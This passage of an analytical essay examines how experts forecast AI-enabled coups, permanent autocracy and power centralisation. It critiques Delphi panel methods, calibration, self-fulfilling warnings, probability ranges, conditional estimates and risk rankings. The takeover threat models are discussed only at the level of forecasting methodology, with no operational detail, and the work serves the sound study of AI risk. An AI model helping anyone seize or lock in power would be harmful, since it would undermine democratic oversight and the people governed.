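Forecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before. Insurers, for example, can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such check exists for AI catastrophes, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. Successful coups have been common, but there is no record of a permanent regime. A forecaster who starts from the frequency of coups and one who starts from the absence of permanent regimes will reach very different estimates of the chance that an AI-enabled coup produces a permanent regime, and the historical record gives no way to tell which starting point is better.

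Leaving out scenarios can make an estimate too low or too high. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current models of AI risk probably give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. That may be true of a model that leaves out some routes to lock-in and gets the rest right. But a model can also leave out ways of recovering, which makes its estimate too high.

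Nobody will ever be able to score a forecast that a political outcome will be permanent. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they consider 10% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results, and people improve by seeing where they went wrong. Someone who gives permanent autocracy a 5% chance and someone who gives it 50% may never learn which of them was closer. They can test their judgement on nearer events, such as whether a country cancels an election, but doing well on those doesn't show that they can predict what will last for centuries.

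The estimates also come from a small circle of people. To join the Delphi panel, experts needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. A historian of how dictatorships fall would not have qualified without also working on AI. The study's authors and participants include Jackson and several co-authors from the workshop paper; Chin, who drew the flowcharts of catastrophic risks; and Ziosi and Barez, who compared surveillance systems in democracies and autocracies.

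Agreement between a survey, a workshop and a set of scenarios is weaker evidence when the same people contributed to all three. The overlap is not improper, since few people work on the subject and Saeri and colleagues needed people who understood it. The Delphi method weakens the evidence further because participants see one another's answers, so by the third round those answers are no longer independent. The method can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread a mistake that most of the panel shares.

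Political forecasts are also harder to check than flood forecasts, because people's reactions to them can change the outcome. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because fears like this led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A warning about AI-enabled coups could similarly lead armies to divide control of their machines. If that prevented the coups, the people who gave the warning would look like alarmists.

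A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Since officers want to be on the winning side, a respected prediction that AI has made coups almost unstoppable could persuade some of them not to resist one. An estimate that governments will inevitably lose control of AI might discourage them from trying to keep it.

### Ranges, conditions and rankings

A range represents uncertainty better than a single figure if readers know what it covers. The ranges here look alike but cover three different kinds of uncertainty. The Delphi study's 12.1% to 24.8% describes uncertainty about an average, and the researchers' 0% to 70% describes disagreement among individuals. Kauk also asked each model for a range around its own answer, and models that reasoned for longer gave higher upper limits while their best guesses barely changed.

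Which end of a range to use depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may need a cautious upper estimate, while someone choosing where to spend a safety budget can often manage with a lower bound or a rough direction. They also recommend varying the inputs to see which ones move the result. In Carlsmith's chain, lowering the last premise from 95% to 85% reduces the total from 5.1% to 4.6%, while raising the third from 40% to 80% would double it. Research on the third premise, how hard it is to build safe AI, would therefore narrow the range far more than further debate about the last, whether disempowerment is bad.

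Conditional estimates make part of the disagreement easier to settle. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. People can check the conditional forecast in 2040 if AI progress has been rapid by then. It doesn't cover whether the two countries would stay authoritarian, and it has to be combined with the chance of rapid progress to contribute to an overall estimate.

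Conditional estimates also help when people react to forecasts. The Delphi panel gave one figure for a world without new measures and another for a world with them, so governments that respond to the warning don't make the first figure wrong. The fall from 18% to 11% for power centralisation is the panel's judgement of what those measures would achieve. That judgement is rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the measures short, and participants may have imagined quite different policies.

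Rankings avoid false precision, but they can suggest differences that aren't there. The five risks that the Delphi panel considered most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Power centralisation came fourth with 3.47, practically a tie for first. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% selected it, which placed it second of the 24 risks. The panel seems to have taken concentrated power about as seriously as cyberattacks and weapons, but the results don't show that it considered any of these clearly worse than the others.

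A ranking of risks is more useful when it comes with reasons that people can check, as with the argument that a president working with an AI company is more dangerous than a company acting alone. Even with such reasons, a ranking doesn't show how large any of the risks are. A defence ministry with a fixed budget for preventing coups can use a ranking to decide whether to pay for audits or a second supplier of drones. But governments considering a treaty to halt AI development would need at least a rough probability, because they would have to decide whether the danger justified giving up the benefits.
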